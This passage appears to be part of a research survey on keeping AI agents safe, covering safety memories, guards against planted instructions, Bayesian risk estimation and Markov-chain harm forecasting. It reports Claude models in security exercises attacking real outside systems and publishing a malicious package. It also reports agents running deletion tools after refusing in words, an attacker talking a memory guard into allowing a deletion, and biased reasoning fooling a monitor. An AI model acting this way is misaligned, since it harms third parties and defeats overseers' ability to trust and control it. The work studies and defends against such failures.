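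1. The robot opens the fridge and announces that it will put the peach on the plate next.
2. The patch marks the fridge as open and adds the peach, inside the fridge. The graph already lists the plate as stained.
3. Two rules match. The food rule applies because the plate is stained and the robot intends to put a peach on it. A temporal rule says that the robot must close any storage unit before the task ends, and it applies because the fridge is open.
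4. The planning model receives a skill for each rule and chooses what to do.
5. After the run, a program checks the saved copies of the graph to see whether the robot resolved each hazard in time.

The first version of the fridge skill instructed the robot to close the door as soon as possible, which caused a problem at step 4. The robot shut the fridge with the peach still inside, wiped the plate, then reopened the fridge and immediately closed it. The revised version instructed the robot to close the door only after taking out all the items it needed. The robot could then wipe the plate, move the peach onto it and shut the fridge.

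For the food rule, the check at step 5 starts from the moment the rule matched. If the plate became clean before the robot put the peach on it, the program saves that part of the run as a success. If the plate was still stained when the peach went onto it, the program saves that part as a failure. The fridge rule has a later deadline, the end of the task.

Once a rule has three recorded successes or three recorded failures, the agent's own model compares the cases and rewrites the skill, without needing human labels. The system then discards those cases and starts collecting again.

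However, closing the fridge too early still satisfies the fridge rule, because the rule requires only a closed door. The check doesn't distinguish the clumsy run from the efficient one, so the model that rewrites the skill has to detect the difference.

### How much the memory helps

Sima and colleagues tested the system on 150 of the 161 *IS-Bench* tasks, leaving out 11 that the simulator could not run or display reliably. They ran each task once. The table gives percentages with the plain prompt first, then with the memory.

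| Model | Task success | Safe Success | Pre | Post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 69.3 → 71.3 | 18.4 → 48.7 | 17.2 → 46.8 | 46.2 → 89.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 70.5 → 76.9 | 25.2 → 58.7 | 16.7 → 61.5 | 76.0 → 94.1 |
| GPT-4o | 77.7 → 81.3 | 35.3 → 66.2 | 15.4 → 70.9 | 72.0 → 96.8 |

Safe Success rose by at least 30 points for every model, far more than chance would explain. The small increases in task success could be due to chance, but there is no sign of the losses that safety reasoning caused in most models. The share of GPT-4o's finished tasks that were free of safety violations rose from 45% with the plain prompt to 81% with the memory.

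The larger models gained most on the conditions that apply before a risky step, where the Pre score rose by 30 points for the 8B model and by 55 for GPT-4o. Sima and colleagues think stronger models are better at turning general advice into the right action on the right object.

The 8B model with memory also had a slightly higher Safe Success (48.7%) than GPT-5.2 (45.3%) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (46.0%), which both used safety reasoning. These differences are too small to rank the models, and a larger model maintained the 8B model's graph. Neither GPT-5.2 nor Gemini had the memory, so how much the memory would help a newer model is unknown.

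To find out which parts matter, Sima and colleagues removed or replaced them one at a time, using Qwen3-VL-8B.

| Version | Task success | Safe Success | Pre | Post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 71.3 | 48.7 | 46.8 | 89.4 |
| Graph rebuilt from scratch at every step | 68.7 | 40.0 | 45.2 | 72.3 |
| Rules without skills | 71.3 | 28.1 | 35.6 | 55.4 |
| Graph alone, in the prompt | not reported | 28.0 | 19.2 | 57.5 |
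| Rules chosen by text similarity | 62.0 | 24.0 | 26.8 | 76.0 |
| Raw past cases in place of skills | 68.0 | 21.3 | 28.0 | 42.0 |
| No memory | 69.3 | 18.4 | 17.2 | 46.2 |

Rebuilding the graph at every step is the closest test of the tap problem, because a rebuilt graph contains only what the cameras show now. Post fell by 17 points, but Pre hardly changed, presumably because an object the robot is about to use is usually in view. Safe Success fell by 8.7 points, or 13 tasks. That would be weak evidence by itself, but Post also fell, and it covers many more conditions.

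Keeping a good record did little without instructions for using it. The agent completed 28.0% of tasks safely (Safe Success) with the graph alone. With rules but no skills, it completed 28.1% safely, even though it learned which safety principle applied when it mattered. GPT-4o did much better when Lu and colleagues listed the safety conditions in its prompt, but it was a stronger model and the instructions were specific to the task. The small model may have struggled to work out which actions would satisfy a general principle.

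Raw past cases were a poor substitute for skills. They show what a robot did with particular objects in one kitchen, and the model has to infer what applies in another.

Choosing rules by text similarity also did badly, with task success 9 points lower than the full system's. This version compared a description of the whole scene with each rule and picked the two closest matches. A description of a kitchen mentions many things unrelated to the next action, and irrelevant rules seem to have distracted the agent.

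The memory requires an extra model call at every step. The two models together generate about 122 tokens (word fragments) per step, compared with 40 for the plain prompt and 140 for safety reasoning. The 122-token figure excludes the images and text that the second model reads.

### Learning to handle known hazards

Sima and colleagues measured the learning loop separately. They gave each rule a basic skill derived from one safe run, then had Qwen3-VL-8B revise its skills as it worked through 60 tasks. After every 20 tasks, they froze the skills and tested the agent on the same 90 held-out tasks.

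Adding a memory of basic skills raised Safe Success on the held-out tasks only from 17.8% to 20.0%, and task success dropped from 63.3% to 60.0%. The agent tended to deal with temporal risks too soon. After it had learned from 60 tasks, Safe Success reached 42.2% (38 of 90 tasks, up from 18 with the basic skills) and task success was 64.4%. The 42.2% is probably a better guide to performance in a new kitchen than the 48.7% from the main test, because the main test's 150 tasks included the 60 used here for learning.

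Some revisions fixed practical problems. In one task, the robot had to put detergent in a cabinet, but the first one it opened contained a jar of jam. The original skill included an instruction to use a cabinet without food. The robot chose one but couldn't put the detergent inside because the door was closed. The revised skill included an instruction to open the other cabinet first.

The safety principles and tags are fixed in advance, which limits what the loop can learn. The rewriting prompt allows the model to revise one existing skill at a time and nothing else. The robot can therefore get better at separating detergent from food, but practice won't lead it to write a new rule for a hazard that the existing rules don't cover.

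Errors in the graph also limit learning. Sima and colleagues report that the model maintaining it sometimes misses small or partly hidden objects. If it misses a stain on a plate, no rule is triggered and the robot puts food on the dirty plate. The check after the run reads the same graph, so it records no failure for the robot to learn from. This may happen more often in a real kitchen, which doesn't come with the list of objects that the simulator provides.

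### A safety memory for software agents

A fixed list of conditions such as "wet" and "open" suits a kitchen better than an office, where the danger may depend on what a document says and who is about to receive it. *Safeguarding LLM Agents against Long-Horizon Threats via Shadow Memory* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps its record in ordinary prose instead. ShadowMem, first called *MAGE* (Memory As Guardrail Enforcement), is meant to stop attacks that spread over many steps, whether they come from the user or from someone who plants instructions in material the agent reads.

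ShadowMem works alongside the agent and makes two calculations before each action:

mₜ = M(mₜ₋₁, xₜ₋₁)

(dₜ, eₜ) = J(aₜ | mₜ)

Here, xₜ₋₁ is the latest exchange, made up of the agent's last action, its result and any new message from the user. The memory manager M uses it to update the safety memory from mₜ₋₁ to mₜ. The judge J then reads the new memory and the proposed action aₜ, and returns a decision dₜ and a reason eₜ. If J rejects the action, the run stops and a human operator receives the reason. M and J are the same small model, Qwen3-4B, with different prompts.

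The memory contains a summary of what the user wants, security-relevant facts and any resemblance to a known attack pattern. In one test, an attacker posing as a user asked an agent to find a strategy document, look up a contact and email the document to that person. ShadowMem recorded after the first step that the document was confidential, and after the second that the contact worked for a potential competitor. It allowed both steps but rejected the email. Dhodapkar and Pishori's SafetyDrift addresses similar sequences but reduces the run to a three-part safety state.

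A short memory also reduces the amount of text a judge has to read. If the judge rereads the whole transcript before every action, the total grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, whereas with a memory of limited length it grows in proportion to the number of steps.

The difficulty is deciding what to keep, since a detail that seems unimportant now may matter three steps later. Wang and colleagues trained the memory manager by trial and error, with a reward for each version of the memory:

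R(mₜ) = Σₖ₌ₜᵀ γᵏ⁻ᵗ · 1[dₖ is correct]

T is the last step, and the term in brackets is 1 if the judge's decision at step k was right and 0 otherwise. A note therefore gets credit for later decisions it may have helped the judge get right. With γ = 0.25, a correct decision one step later counts a quarter as much as an immediate one, and a correct decision two steps later counts a sixteenth as much. There are also smaller penalties for long memories and badly formatted output.

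### Results with attackers

Wang and colleagues first tested ShadowMem on an agent running GPT-5.1. The attackers posed as users and broke harmful goals into innocent-looking steps. Every attack succeeded when the agent had no defence. ShadowMem reduced the success rate to 8.3%, and the agent still completed 94.4% of its legitimate tasks. These percentages are consistent with two of 24 attacks succeeding and one of 18 legitimate tasks failing.

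The important comparison is with a judge that had the same training but read the raw transcript. It let through 16.7% of the attacks, allowed 77.8% of the legitimate tasks, and used 12,900 extra tokens per task, compared with ShadowMem's 7,000. ShadowMem clearly uses fewer tokens, but the test was so small that the two systems differed by only two attacks and three legitimate tasks, so the results only suggest that ShadowMem is more accurate.

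Adding a memory without training was useless, because the untrained version stopped every attack by rejecting everything, including all the legitimate tasks. As with the kitchen graph, a record of dangers didn't help until the system had learned how to use it.

A second test gives better evidence that the memory helps. Attackers planted instructions in the web pages and messages that an agent running GPT-4o-mini read while doing banking and office-chat tasks. The attack success rate, averaged over five kinds of attack, was 49.3% with no defence, 5.4% with the trained judge that read raw transcripts, and 0.7% with ShadowMem. The agent completed 59.5% of its legitimate tasks with ShadowMem and 51.4% with the other judge.

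That test was probably easier than a real deployment. All five kinds of attack also appeared in the training data. Wang and colleagues paired 43 user tasks with 14 attacker goals and split the pairs at random, so the same tasks and goals could appear in both training and testing, in different combinations.

### Claims that the record cannot check

A safety memory can preserve false information as reliably as true information. Some attackers told ShadowMem directly that the security team had approved an action. The untrained version recorded the claim as a fact, while the trained version recorded it as a warning sign because nothing in the run supported it.

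Wang and colleagues also tested a stronger attacker, which succeeded more often. They let a coding agent running GPT-5.5 read ShadowMem's memory and reasons for rejection, then rewrite the attack, and its success rate was 25.0%. In one case, where the goal was to delete a confidential strategy document, the attacker's request explained in advance everything that the memory was likely to record. The attacker claimed that the document was an outdated export, which was why it still had a confidential label, and that colleagues still had access only because nobody had removed it after moving them to the approved copy. ShadowMem accepted this explanation and allowed the deletion. The claims all concerned matters outside the run, so nothing that the agent under attack saw could contradict them.

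People can give an agent false information without meaning to. In Anthropic's security exercises, the prompts included the mistaken claim that the models had no internet access. An agent that stored this claim as a settled fact would have carried the mistake into every later decision. Recording who made the claim, along with any evidence the agent later saw against it, would have been safer.

### SafeAgent's session state

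*SafeAgent* (Liu, Ilyushin and colleagues, 2026) proposes another defence against planted instructions that keeps a state throughout a session. A controller around the agent's loop decides what happens to each action, while a "decision core" stores the session state and updates it as the session develops, so that later decisions can take earlier events into account. The core also assesses the risks in new material, weighs usefulness against drawbacks, models the consequences of acting and settles conflicts between policies.

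Liu and colleagues report that SafeAgent resisted attacks better than an unprotected agent and better than guardrails that only filter text, on two collections of attacks, Agent Security Bench and InjecAgent. Its performance on ordinary tasks remained competitive. A published table of scores lists 74.51 on Agent Security Bench for performance without an attack, which measures usefulness, not protection. It also lists 31.57 for InjecAgent's direct-harm attacks. If this is an attack success rate, the usual measure on InjecAgent, nearly a third of those attacks still worked. The figure isn't comparable with ShadowMem's 0.7%, because the tasks and agents were different.

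SafeAgent's balance between safety and usefulness depended on its settings for recovery confidence and the weight of each policy. Two operators using different settings could therefore make different decisions from the same session state.

We can learn little about accidents like Grigorev's from the published attack results for ShadowMem and SafeAgent. His case involved no attacker, and the agent was trying to do what the user wanted, so a record of the user's intentions and known attack patterns might have given it no reason to stop.

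## Revising the probability of harm as evidence arrives

A state record works best for facts that an agent can observe directly, such as a stain on a plate, but often the agent has only clues. Suppose an agent is about to reset a database and has not read whether the database is live or a test copy. It can see the server's name, the backup schedule and the age of the newest entries, and each of these makes one answer somewhat more likely. Bayes' rule, a basic result of probability theory, determines how far each clue should move the agent's estimate of the probability that the database is live.

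### Bayes' rule as odds

After an observation o, the rule gives these two probabilities:

P(live | o) = P(o | live) · P(live) / P(o)

P(test | o) = P(o | test) · P(test) / P(o)

P(live) is the prior, meaning the probability of "live" before the observation. P(o | live) is the probability of the observation if the database is live. P(o), the overall probability of the observation, is hard to estimate, but dividing one equation by the other cancels it:

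P(live | o) / P(test | o) = [P(live) / P(test)] × [P(o | live) / P(o | test)]

The posterior odds of "live" against "test" equal the prior odds times the likelihood ratio. A ratio above 1 favours "live", a ratio below 1 favours "test", and a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, however striking the observation looks.

Suppose the agent starts by giving 5% to the database being live, which is odds of 1 to 19. It then notices three things (with made-up percentages):

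- The server's name contains "prod", as do the names of 60% of live databases and 15% of test copies. The ratio is 4.
- Somebody has scheduled hourly backups, as people do for 50% of live databases and 10% of test copies. The ratio is 5.
- New entries arrived in the last minute, which happens in 90% of live databases and 30% of test copies. The ratio is 3.

If the observations are independent, the ratios multiply to 60. The posterior odds are 60 to 19, so the probability that the database is live is 60/79, or 76%. The backup schedule, the strongest of the three clues, would alone have raised the probability only to 21%.

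The probability of harm also depends on what the agent does next. Suppose the probability that the database is live is 0.76, and a reset destroys valuable data in 90% of live databases and never in test copies. The probability that a reset causes harm is then 0.76 × 0.9, or 68%. Reading a single entry carries almost no risk whether the database is live or a test copy. Whether the agent should proceed, stop or check further also depends on how serious a mistake would be.

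### Overlapping clues and priors of zero

Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the observations are independent within each hypothesis. In other words, once we know that a database is a test copy, its name must tell us nothing more about its backup schedule, and the same must hold for live databases. Otherwise, the ratio for each new observation has to take account of the earlier ones:

P(o₂ | o₁, live) / P(o₂ | o₁, test)

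Suppose the team makes some of its test copies by cloning a live server with all its settings and incoming data. A test copy with "prod" in its name is almost certainly a clone, and a clone has the same backup schedule and receives the same new entries as the original. Once the agent has seen the name, the other two observations are about equally likely whether the server is live or a test copy, so their ratios fall to about 1. The correct odds are 4 to 19, a probability of 17%. An agent that multiplied all three ratios would in effect count one clue three times and reach 76%.

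Reassuring evidence can also come from a shared source. If five files describe an environment as a sandbox because somebody copied them all from one template, together they provide about as much evidence as one file.

If an agent starts by giving a live database a probability of zero, no evidence can change its mind, because zero times any likelihood ratio is still zero. Evidence can still raise a very small prior. If the agent starts at 1 in 20,000, fifteen independent observations, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, raise the probability to 62%.

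An agent that leaves a possibility off its list of hypotheses in effect gives it a prior of zero. Suppose a database is a test copy that forwards its changes to the live one. An agent that considers only "live database" and "isolated test copy" will divide 100% of the probability between them, and the resulting probabilities won't show that the true answer is missing.

### When the situation changes

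The calculation so far assumes that the database stays what it is while the agent investigates. An agent's own actions can change the situation, so the belief state bₜ needs two steps each time, which together make up a Bayesian filter. The agent first predicts what its last action may have changed, then updates on what it observes:

b̃ₜ(s) = Σₛ′ P(s | s′, aₜ₋₁) · bₜ₋₁(s′)

bₜ(s) = G(oₜ | s) · b̃ₜ(s) / Σⱼ G(oₜ | j) · b̃ₜ(j)

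P(s | s′, aₜ₋₁) is the probability that the last action, aₜ₋₁, moves the world from state s′ to state s. G(oₜ | s) is the probability of the new observation, oₜ, in state s. The denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the agent assigns a 5% probability to being connected to the live database. It then runs a setup script that has a 20% chance of switching a test connection to the live one. The prediction step gives 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.24, so the risk rises almost fivefold before the agent sees anything new. If the agent then finds obviously invented customer names, which are four times as likely to appear in a test copy as in the live database, the probability falls to 7%.

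Unpacking the archive in Grigorev's accident was such an action. The prediction step would have raised the estimated probability of harm at that point, before the agent proposed to destroy anything.

### A language model as the source of evidence

The practical difficulty is G. Nobody has a table of how often a particular email or code comment would appear if a database were live. Dixon (2026), in *Belief at Risk*, proposes using a language model to fill this gap. The model reads the new observations along with definitions of the possible states, and returns an evidence vector qₜ, which assigns a probability to each state. It doesn't choose the agent's actions. The filter then uses the vector in place of G:

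bₜ(s) = qₜ(s)^η · b̃ₜ(s) / Σⱼ qₜ(j)^η · b̃ₜ(j)

The exponent η lies between 0 and 1 and controls how much weight the model's opinion gets. At η = 0 the filter ignores the model, and at η = 1 it takes the vector at face value. Dixon recommends values below 1 because language models can be overconfident. With two states, the exponent applies directly to the likelihood ratio, so at η = 0.5 a ratio of 4 counts as only 2. In the database example, the probability of "live" would develop as follows:

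| Latest observation | Ratio | η = 1 | η = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | 5% | 5% |
| "prod" in the name | 4 | 17% | 10% |
| Hourly backups | 5 | 51% | 19% |
| New entries | 3 | 76% | 29% |

Dixon proves that the new belief is the only distribution b that minimises this expression:

D_KL(b ‖ b̃ₜ) − η Σₛ b(s) log qₜ(s)

D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far b has moved from the prediction. The other term rewards b for putting probability where the language model put it, and η sets the balance between the two.

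Tempering also gives some protection against overlapping clues. If three observations are one observation repeated, η = 1/3 corrects for the repetition exactly. But if they are independent, the same discount makes the agent too slow to notice danger. The 29% in the table is too low if the ratios are accurate and the clues are independent, and too high if the server is one of the clones. Dixon fixes η in advance, so the filter applies the same discount in either case.

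The evidence vector must also leave out the prior, which the filter applies separately. Suppose only 5% of such databases are live, and the language model, given a name containing "prod", returns an overall estimate of 17% that already includes this prior. The filter treats 17% as evidence that the database is not live and lowers the probability from 5% to about 1%, although the observation should have raised it. The prompt should therefore ask how well each state explains the observation, or ask the model to assume that all states were equally likely beforehand.

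The method requires every entry of qₜ to be above zero, for the same reason that a prior shouldn't be zero. Dixon's experiment used a floor of 10⁻¹², which avoids arithmetic problems but does little to correct a mistaken estimate. Unless the prediction step raises its probability, a state at that floor would need twelve independent observations, each with a likelihood ratio of 10 in its favor, to return to even odds.

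Dixon's paper is named after a risk score that multiplies three things: the uncertainty of the belief, a term that grows with how much the belief has just changed, and the average loss in the worst 5% of cases. This score suits agent safety less well than the filter does, because the uncertainty term is zero when the agent is certain. An agent about to erase a database that it is sure is live would score zero. Dixon points out that a confident agent can be dangerous when it is wrong, but the formula doesn't account for this.

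Dixon tested the system on financial markets, using daily prices from 2021 to 2025 for five large companies and an index fund. The states were four market conditions, from "risk-on" to "crisis". It is unknown how well the system would track hazards for an agent, or what value of η would be right for that purpose.

### Whether language models update this way

An agent without a separate filter has to update its beliefs itself. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) tested how well language models do this by comparing their stated probabilities with the correct posterior. In the ProteinWorld test, a model identified an invented protein from invented laboratory measurements, and the prompt supplied the prior and every probability needed for the calculation. In the second test, a game of Twenty Questions about animals, the researchers used the model's own estimates of how likely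 each answer was for each animal, so this test measured whether the model was consistent with itself.

When five open-weight models answered without reasoning first, all of them diverged from Bayes' rule after a few observations. By the end, they put on average over 30 percentage points less probability on the right answer than an ideal Bayesian agent that chose its own experiments.

Three of the models could also reason before answering, which made their posteriors almost exact in the simpler version of ProteinWorld. With reasoning, the best of them, Gemma 4 31B, also stayed mostly consistent over ten questions in the animal game. In a harder version of ProteinWorld, the likelihoods have no simple formula, so they have to be estimated by computer simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the need for a simulation, but when it couldn't run code, it sometimes reported made-up results. With access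 to Python, it came close to the correct posterior.

Filbry and colleagues also checked whether models' probabilities for related events were consistent with each other. When they asked about each event in a separate conversation, most sets of answers broke the basic rules of probability, for instance by adding up to more than 100%. When they asked within one conversation, Gemini's answers broke the rules in three of 30 scenarios and Gemma's in one. An agent that passes work to sub-agents, or restarts with an empty context, should therefore pass on its probabilities in writing. Filbry and colleagues recommend keeping an explicit record of this kind.

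In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) report a less encouraging result. They had Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B play games in which something about the opponent was hidden, such as its type or its card. They measured the models' beliefs by asking for them and by using probes, which are simple statistical models trained to predict the hidden fact from an LLM's internal activity. The probes were usually more accurate than the models' own answers.

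To judge the updating, Sobotka and colleagues took logarithms, which turn the multiplication in Bayes' rule into addition. For two possible opponent types z and z′, an ideal player's belief changes after the opponent's move aₜ by exactly the logarithm of the likelihood ratio:

log [bₜ(z) / bₜ(z′)] − log [bₜ₋₁(z) / bₜ₋₁(z′)] = log [π_z(aₜ) / π_z′(aₜ)]

Here π_z(aₜ) is the probability that an opponent of type z makes that move. The researchers measured how strongly the two sides correlated across many games. For the beliefs found by the probes, the correlation fell below half its initial value by round 10 in simple two-action games, and by turn 3 in a poker variant and a word game. Llama 3.1's updates were about the right size early on but later became too small. In round 15, the opponent's first and latest moves were easier to recover from Llama's internal activity than the moves in between.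 If the same holds for safety evidence, warnings in the middle of a long run are the most likely to have too little effect.

The two studies are compatible given their different settings. Filbry and colleagues' successful models could write out the whole calculation before answering. Sobotka and colleagues told their models to reply with only the letter of an action, and applied the probes just before that reply. Filbry and colleagues' models also did badly when they had to answer at once. The interactions were roughly as long in both studies, so the opportunity to reason probably explains more of the difference in results than the number of observations does. Nobody has tested this by varying only the reasoning in the same long game.

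Real agents face a harder task than the one in ProteinWorld because they aren't given the likelihoods. They have to estimate how probable an observation would be under each hypothesis, often when only one hypothesis would let them finish the job.

### Claude models with an unexpected live connection

Anthropic's four security incidents show what can go wrong in that position. The exercises required Claude models to break into a fictional organisation's systems and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The prompts wrongly ruled out internet access and didn't specify which systems were in scope. Each of the seven runs lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours, during which the models collected a great deal of evidence about where they were.

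Anthropic attributed the first three incidents mainly to the faulty set-up in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026). It argued that security exercises commonly include realistic details, so a realistic target was not clear evidence that it lay outside the simulation. In Bayesian terms, a convincing company website is about as likely in a good exercise as on the real internet, so its likelihood ratio is near 1. The prompt also justified a low prior probability that the connection was live.

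That argument holds for appearances, but the models also met stronger evidence. Claude Mythos 5, which published a malicious package on PyPI, a public repository of Python software, encountered many real internet domains and a registration page with bot protection. Outside security scanners then installed its package. The internal research model found a security certificate that exactly matched the genuine one. Each of these would be somewhat hard for an organiser to imitate, so each should have had a ratio above 1. Together, such clues can overcome even a very low prior if they are reasonably independent, as the example of fifteen weak clues shows.

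Mythos 5 considered that it might be on the real internet. It wrote that the bot protection "smells like the REAL internet", and that publishing the package there would be a real attack and not acceptable. In its next step, it decided that it was probably in a simulation. According to Anthropic, its reasons included that it didn't recognise the certificate authorities, which were genuine, and that the systems gave the year as 2026, which was correct.

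In its longer investigation, which took about 50,000 tokens of reasoning, the research model found some evidence of a simulation. A well-known public storage location was missing, and some replies came back implausibly fast.

The model settled on the explanation that it was in a perfect replica of the internet. Such a replica would produce the same observations as the real internet, so no observation could count against this explanation. Its weakness is its low prior probability, because very few organisers would build a copy of the internet for one exercise. If a model assumes a more elaborate simulation whenever the evidence contradicts a simpler one, without giving the new explanation a lower prior, it can never find out that it is wrong.

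The fictional company was simulated, but the internet was real. A model that considered only "everything is simulated" and "everything is real" could take sound evidence that the company was simulated as evidence that the internet was too. Mythos 5 seems to have reasoned this way.

Outside critics of the July account argued that models tend to adopt whatever beliefs allow them to complete a task. They also argued that Anthropic could not establish what a model believed by reading its written reasoning. They suggested altering that reasoning to see whether the behaviour changed, and using tools to examine the model's internal activity. They pointed out that three models in three different exercises could not show whether newer models behaved better.

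### What the September assessment found

Anthropic ran tests of these kinds and published the results on 9 September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The company now described the models' reasoning as biased and accepted that it should not have based such strong claims about their beliefs on the models' own statements.

In one test, Anthropic showed each tool output from the Mythos 5 run to a separate copy of the model, without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 clearly labelled its evidence as real in only three cases, or about 1%. For the research model's period of deliberation, separate copies judged 66% of the outputs to be real, compared with 31% in the original run.

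Part of this gap would exist even without bias. The copies hadn't read the prompt, so they had no reason to start from a low prior, and even a correct reasoner would have been more doubtful after reading it. The copies also had to answer a direct question, whereas Mythos 5 often didn't comment on the issue. The test shows that the model could recognise the evidence, but the percentages overstate how far its reasoning departed from Bayes' rule.

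Changes in the model's answers over time are better evidence of bias. Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged this possibility in about 88% of its answers. The share fell to about 15% by action 250 and was near zero when the package went online. It should have risen, because the evidence that the internet was real had grown in the meantime.

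The answers also changed when there was no new evidence. In one exchange, Mythos 5 gave a 5% probability that its target was real. When asked why it was going ahead anyway, it called the figure a "lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1–2% or less. Across all cases where it admitted some chance of harm and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission 56% of the time and stopped or limited its actions 7% of the time. It was also about twice as likely to acknowledge harm (27% versus 13%) when told that its answer was a private note.

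Anthropic's tools for reading internal activity gave weaker support. In 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 called its environment simulated, one tool produced a description indicating that the environment was real. The tool can invent things, and Anthropic treats the result as only suggestive.

The research model eventually stopped after it saw the name of a real company, and Anthropic cited this in July as a hopeful sign. When Anthropic later replayed the run from the point where the model saw the name, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of attempts. If each stretch of ten actions had an independent 5.5% chance of ending in a stop, the model would stop within 100 actions 43% of the time. If the same mistaken reasoning carried over from one stretch to the next, the model might never stop.

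The evidence did have some effect, because replacing the company's name with a fictional one reduced the rate to zero. When Anthropic began the model's reasoning with a statement that the company was real, the model stopped every time. The model therefore acted on the right conclusion when given it, but seldom reached it unaided.

Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise because the two had nearly the same name and it could reach the company from the exercise network. In replays, the model acted against the target 69% of the time without further evidence that the company was real and 67% of the time with it. A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted cut this to 23%. Further evidence that the company was real made little difference because the important uncertainty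 was whether the model had permission.

Anthropic found no single cause for the bias. The models may have learned a poor prior, because many of their training environments are simulations. A model that assumes it is in a simulation will usually be right during training, and may carry the assumption into places where it is wrong. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in 82% of runs, compared with 31% and 33% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models took these actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. They were correct in this test, so their rate in a real system could be lower.

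Biased reasoning can also mislead a second model supervising the first. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, and about 50% when it saw only the actions and their results. This is a reason to give a separate risk estimator the raw observations without the agent's interpretation. In the research model's run, though, the monitor would probably have missed the incident if the model had not eventually written about the harm it had caused.

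### Recognising a risk and acting anyway

A correct probability of harm prevents harm only if it changes what the agent does. Anthropic tested this by replaying the Mythos 5 run from just before the model committed to publishing its package, with stronger signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45%.

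Only explicit statements made a large difference. When Anthropic added a line identifying the target as a live host on the public internet, the model stopped trying to publish the package by the original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated alternative. A reminder to stay within the systems named in the task stopped the model 90% of the time if it came immediately before the next action, but only 40% of the time if the model took three turns in between. An agent's risk estimate may similarly lose influence over its decisions unless it is repeated before each action.

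Sobotka and colleagues found a similar gap in games with no safety issue, where models had the relevant information internally but made poor use of it. The researchers used probes to identify the models' beliefs and calculated the best move for each belief. In about 95% of the two-action games, that move would have earned more on average than the model's own choices. Stating the belief in the prompt changed how the models played but did not reliably improve their play.

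An agent's actions can contradict its words even after an outright refusal. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents*, asked seven models to delete a patient's record "just for fun". Six refused in words, but four of those (DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5) then used their tools. In one run, the agent called the request unethical and illegal, read the patient database several times, and then tried to run code that would delete the record.

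This small pilot used older models and ran each one once on that task. The scoring counted any tool call as a violation, even one that only read a file, so some of the four models may not have tried to delete anything. The danger was clear from the request itself, so the agents didn't have to discover it.

Yu and colleagues blame the agent loop. In a chat, a refusal ends the exchange, but in a loop it is just more text in the history, and the software calls the model again with the task still unfinished. They propose a separate layer that compares each action with what the agent has said and can end the run. When they applied the layer's logic to the recorded failures, it flagged every one before the first change to the data. But they had taken that logic from the program that scored the runs, so this was an easy test.

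Anthropic's replays are better evidence that having a way to stop matters. When the instructions gave the research model a command for ending a broken task without penalty, it used the command in every replay within four turns of discovering that its original target had gone offline. In the fourth incident, the early version of Claude Opus 4.6 recognised that its task had become impossible and tried to abort eight times. A configuration error stopped the command from working, and the model went on to break into a third party's machine.

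## Forecasting harm from the record of past runs

A Bayesian filter estimates an agent's current situation. To stop a run before anything goes wrong, a monitor must also estimate where the run is heading, which it can do from records of earlier runs. If half the agents that read a confidential file went on to leak it, the monitor should raise its estimate of the risk when another agent opens such a file. Researchers have built monitors of this kind for office agents, household robots and self-driving cars, using a simple model called a Markov chain.

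### Chains that end in harm

A Markov chain is a set of states with a probability, at each step, of moving from any state to any other. These probabilities depend only on the present state, not on how the system reached it. An absorbing state is one that the system never leaves. Harm that nobody can undo, such as a leaked password, is an absorbing state.

Consider an agent with three possible states. It is Safe until it reads sensitive data, Exposed afterwards, and Violated once it has sent the data to an outsider. The probabilities here are made up:

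| Present state | Next: Safe | Next: Exposed | Next: Violated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Exposed | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Violated | 0 | 0 | 1 |

An Exposed agent avoids harm for five steps with probability 0.9⁵ = 0.59, so its five-step risk is 41%. A Safe agent has to become Exposed first. If v_h is the risk within h steps, then:

v_h(Safe) = 0.8 · v_{h−1}(Safe) + 0.2 · v_{h−1}(Exposed)

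Starting from v₀ = 0 for both states and applying this rule five times gives 15%. For a chain of any size, a computer can get the same numbers by treating the table as a matrix P, raising it to the power h, and reading the "Violated" column.

| Steps ahead | Risk from Safe | Risk from Exposed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 10% |
| 2 | 2% | 19% |
| 5 | 15% | 41% |
| 10 | 41% | 65% |
| 20 | 77% | 88% |

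The agent's long-run behavior depends on the fundamental matrix, N = (I − Q)⁻¹. Q is the part of P that covers moves among the states the agent can still leave, here Safe and Exposed, and I is the identity matrix. Each row of N corresponds to a starting state and gives the average number of steps the agent spends in each state before absorption. In the example, the row for Safe is (5, 10) and the row for Exposed is (0, 10). An agent that starts in Safe therefore takes an average of 15 steps to reach Violated, with 5 spent in Safe and 10 in Exposed.

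Multiplying N by R, the column of one-step probabilities of moving to Violated, gives the probability of ever reaching Violated, which is 10 × 0.1 = 1 from both states. Violation is therefore certain in the long run, but the five-step risks differ by a factor of almost three, so a monitor has to forecast over a limited number of steps to tell the states apart.

### SafetyDrift's record of office tasks

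SafetyDrift, Dhodapkar and Pishori's monitor for data leaks and similar violations, reduces a run to three quantities:

- data exposure, the most sensitive data the agent has read so far (five levels, from none to credentials);
- tool power, the most powerful kind of tool it has used so far (reading, writing files, running code or using the network);
- reversibility, whether somebody could undo what it has done (three levels).

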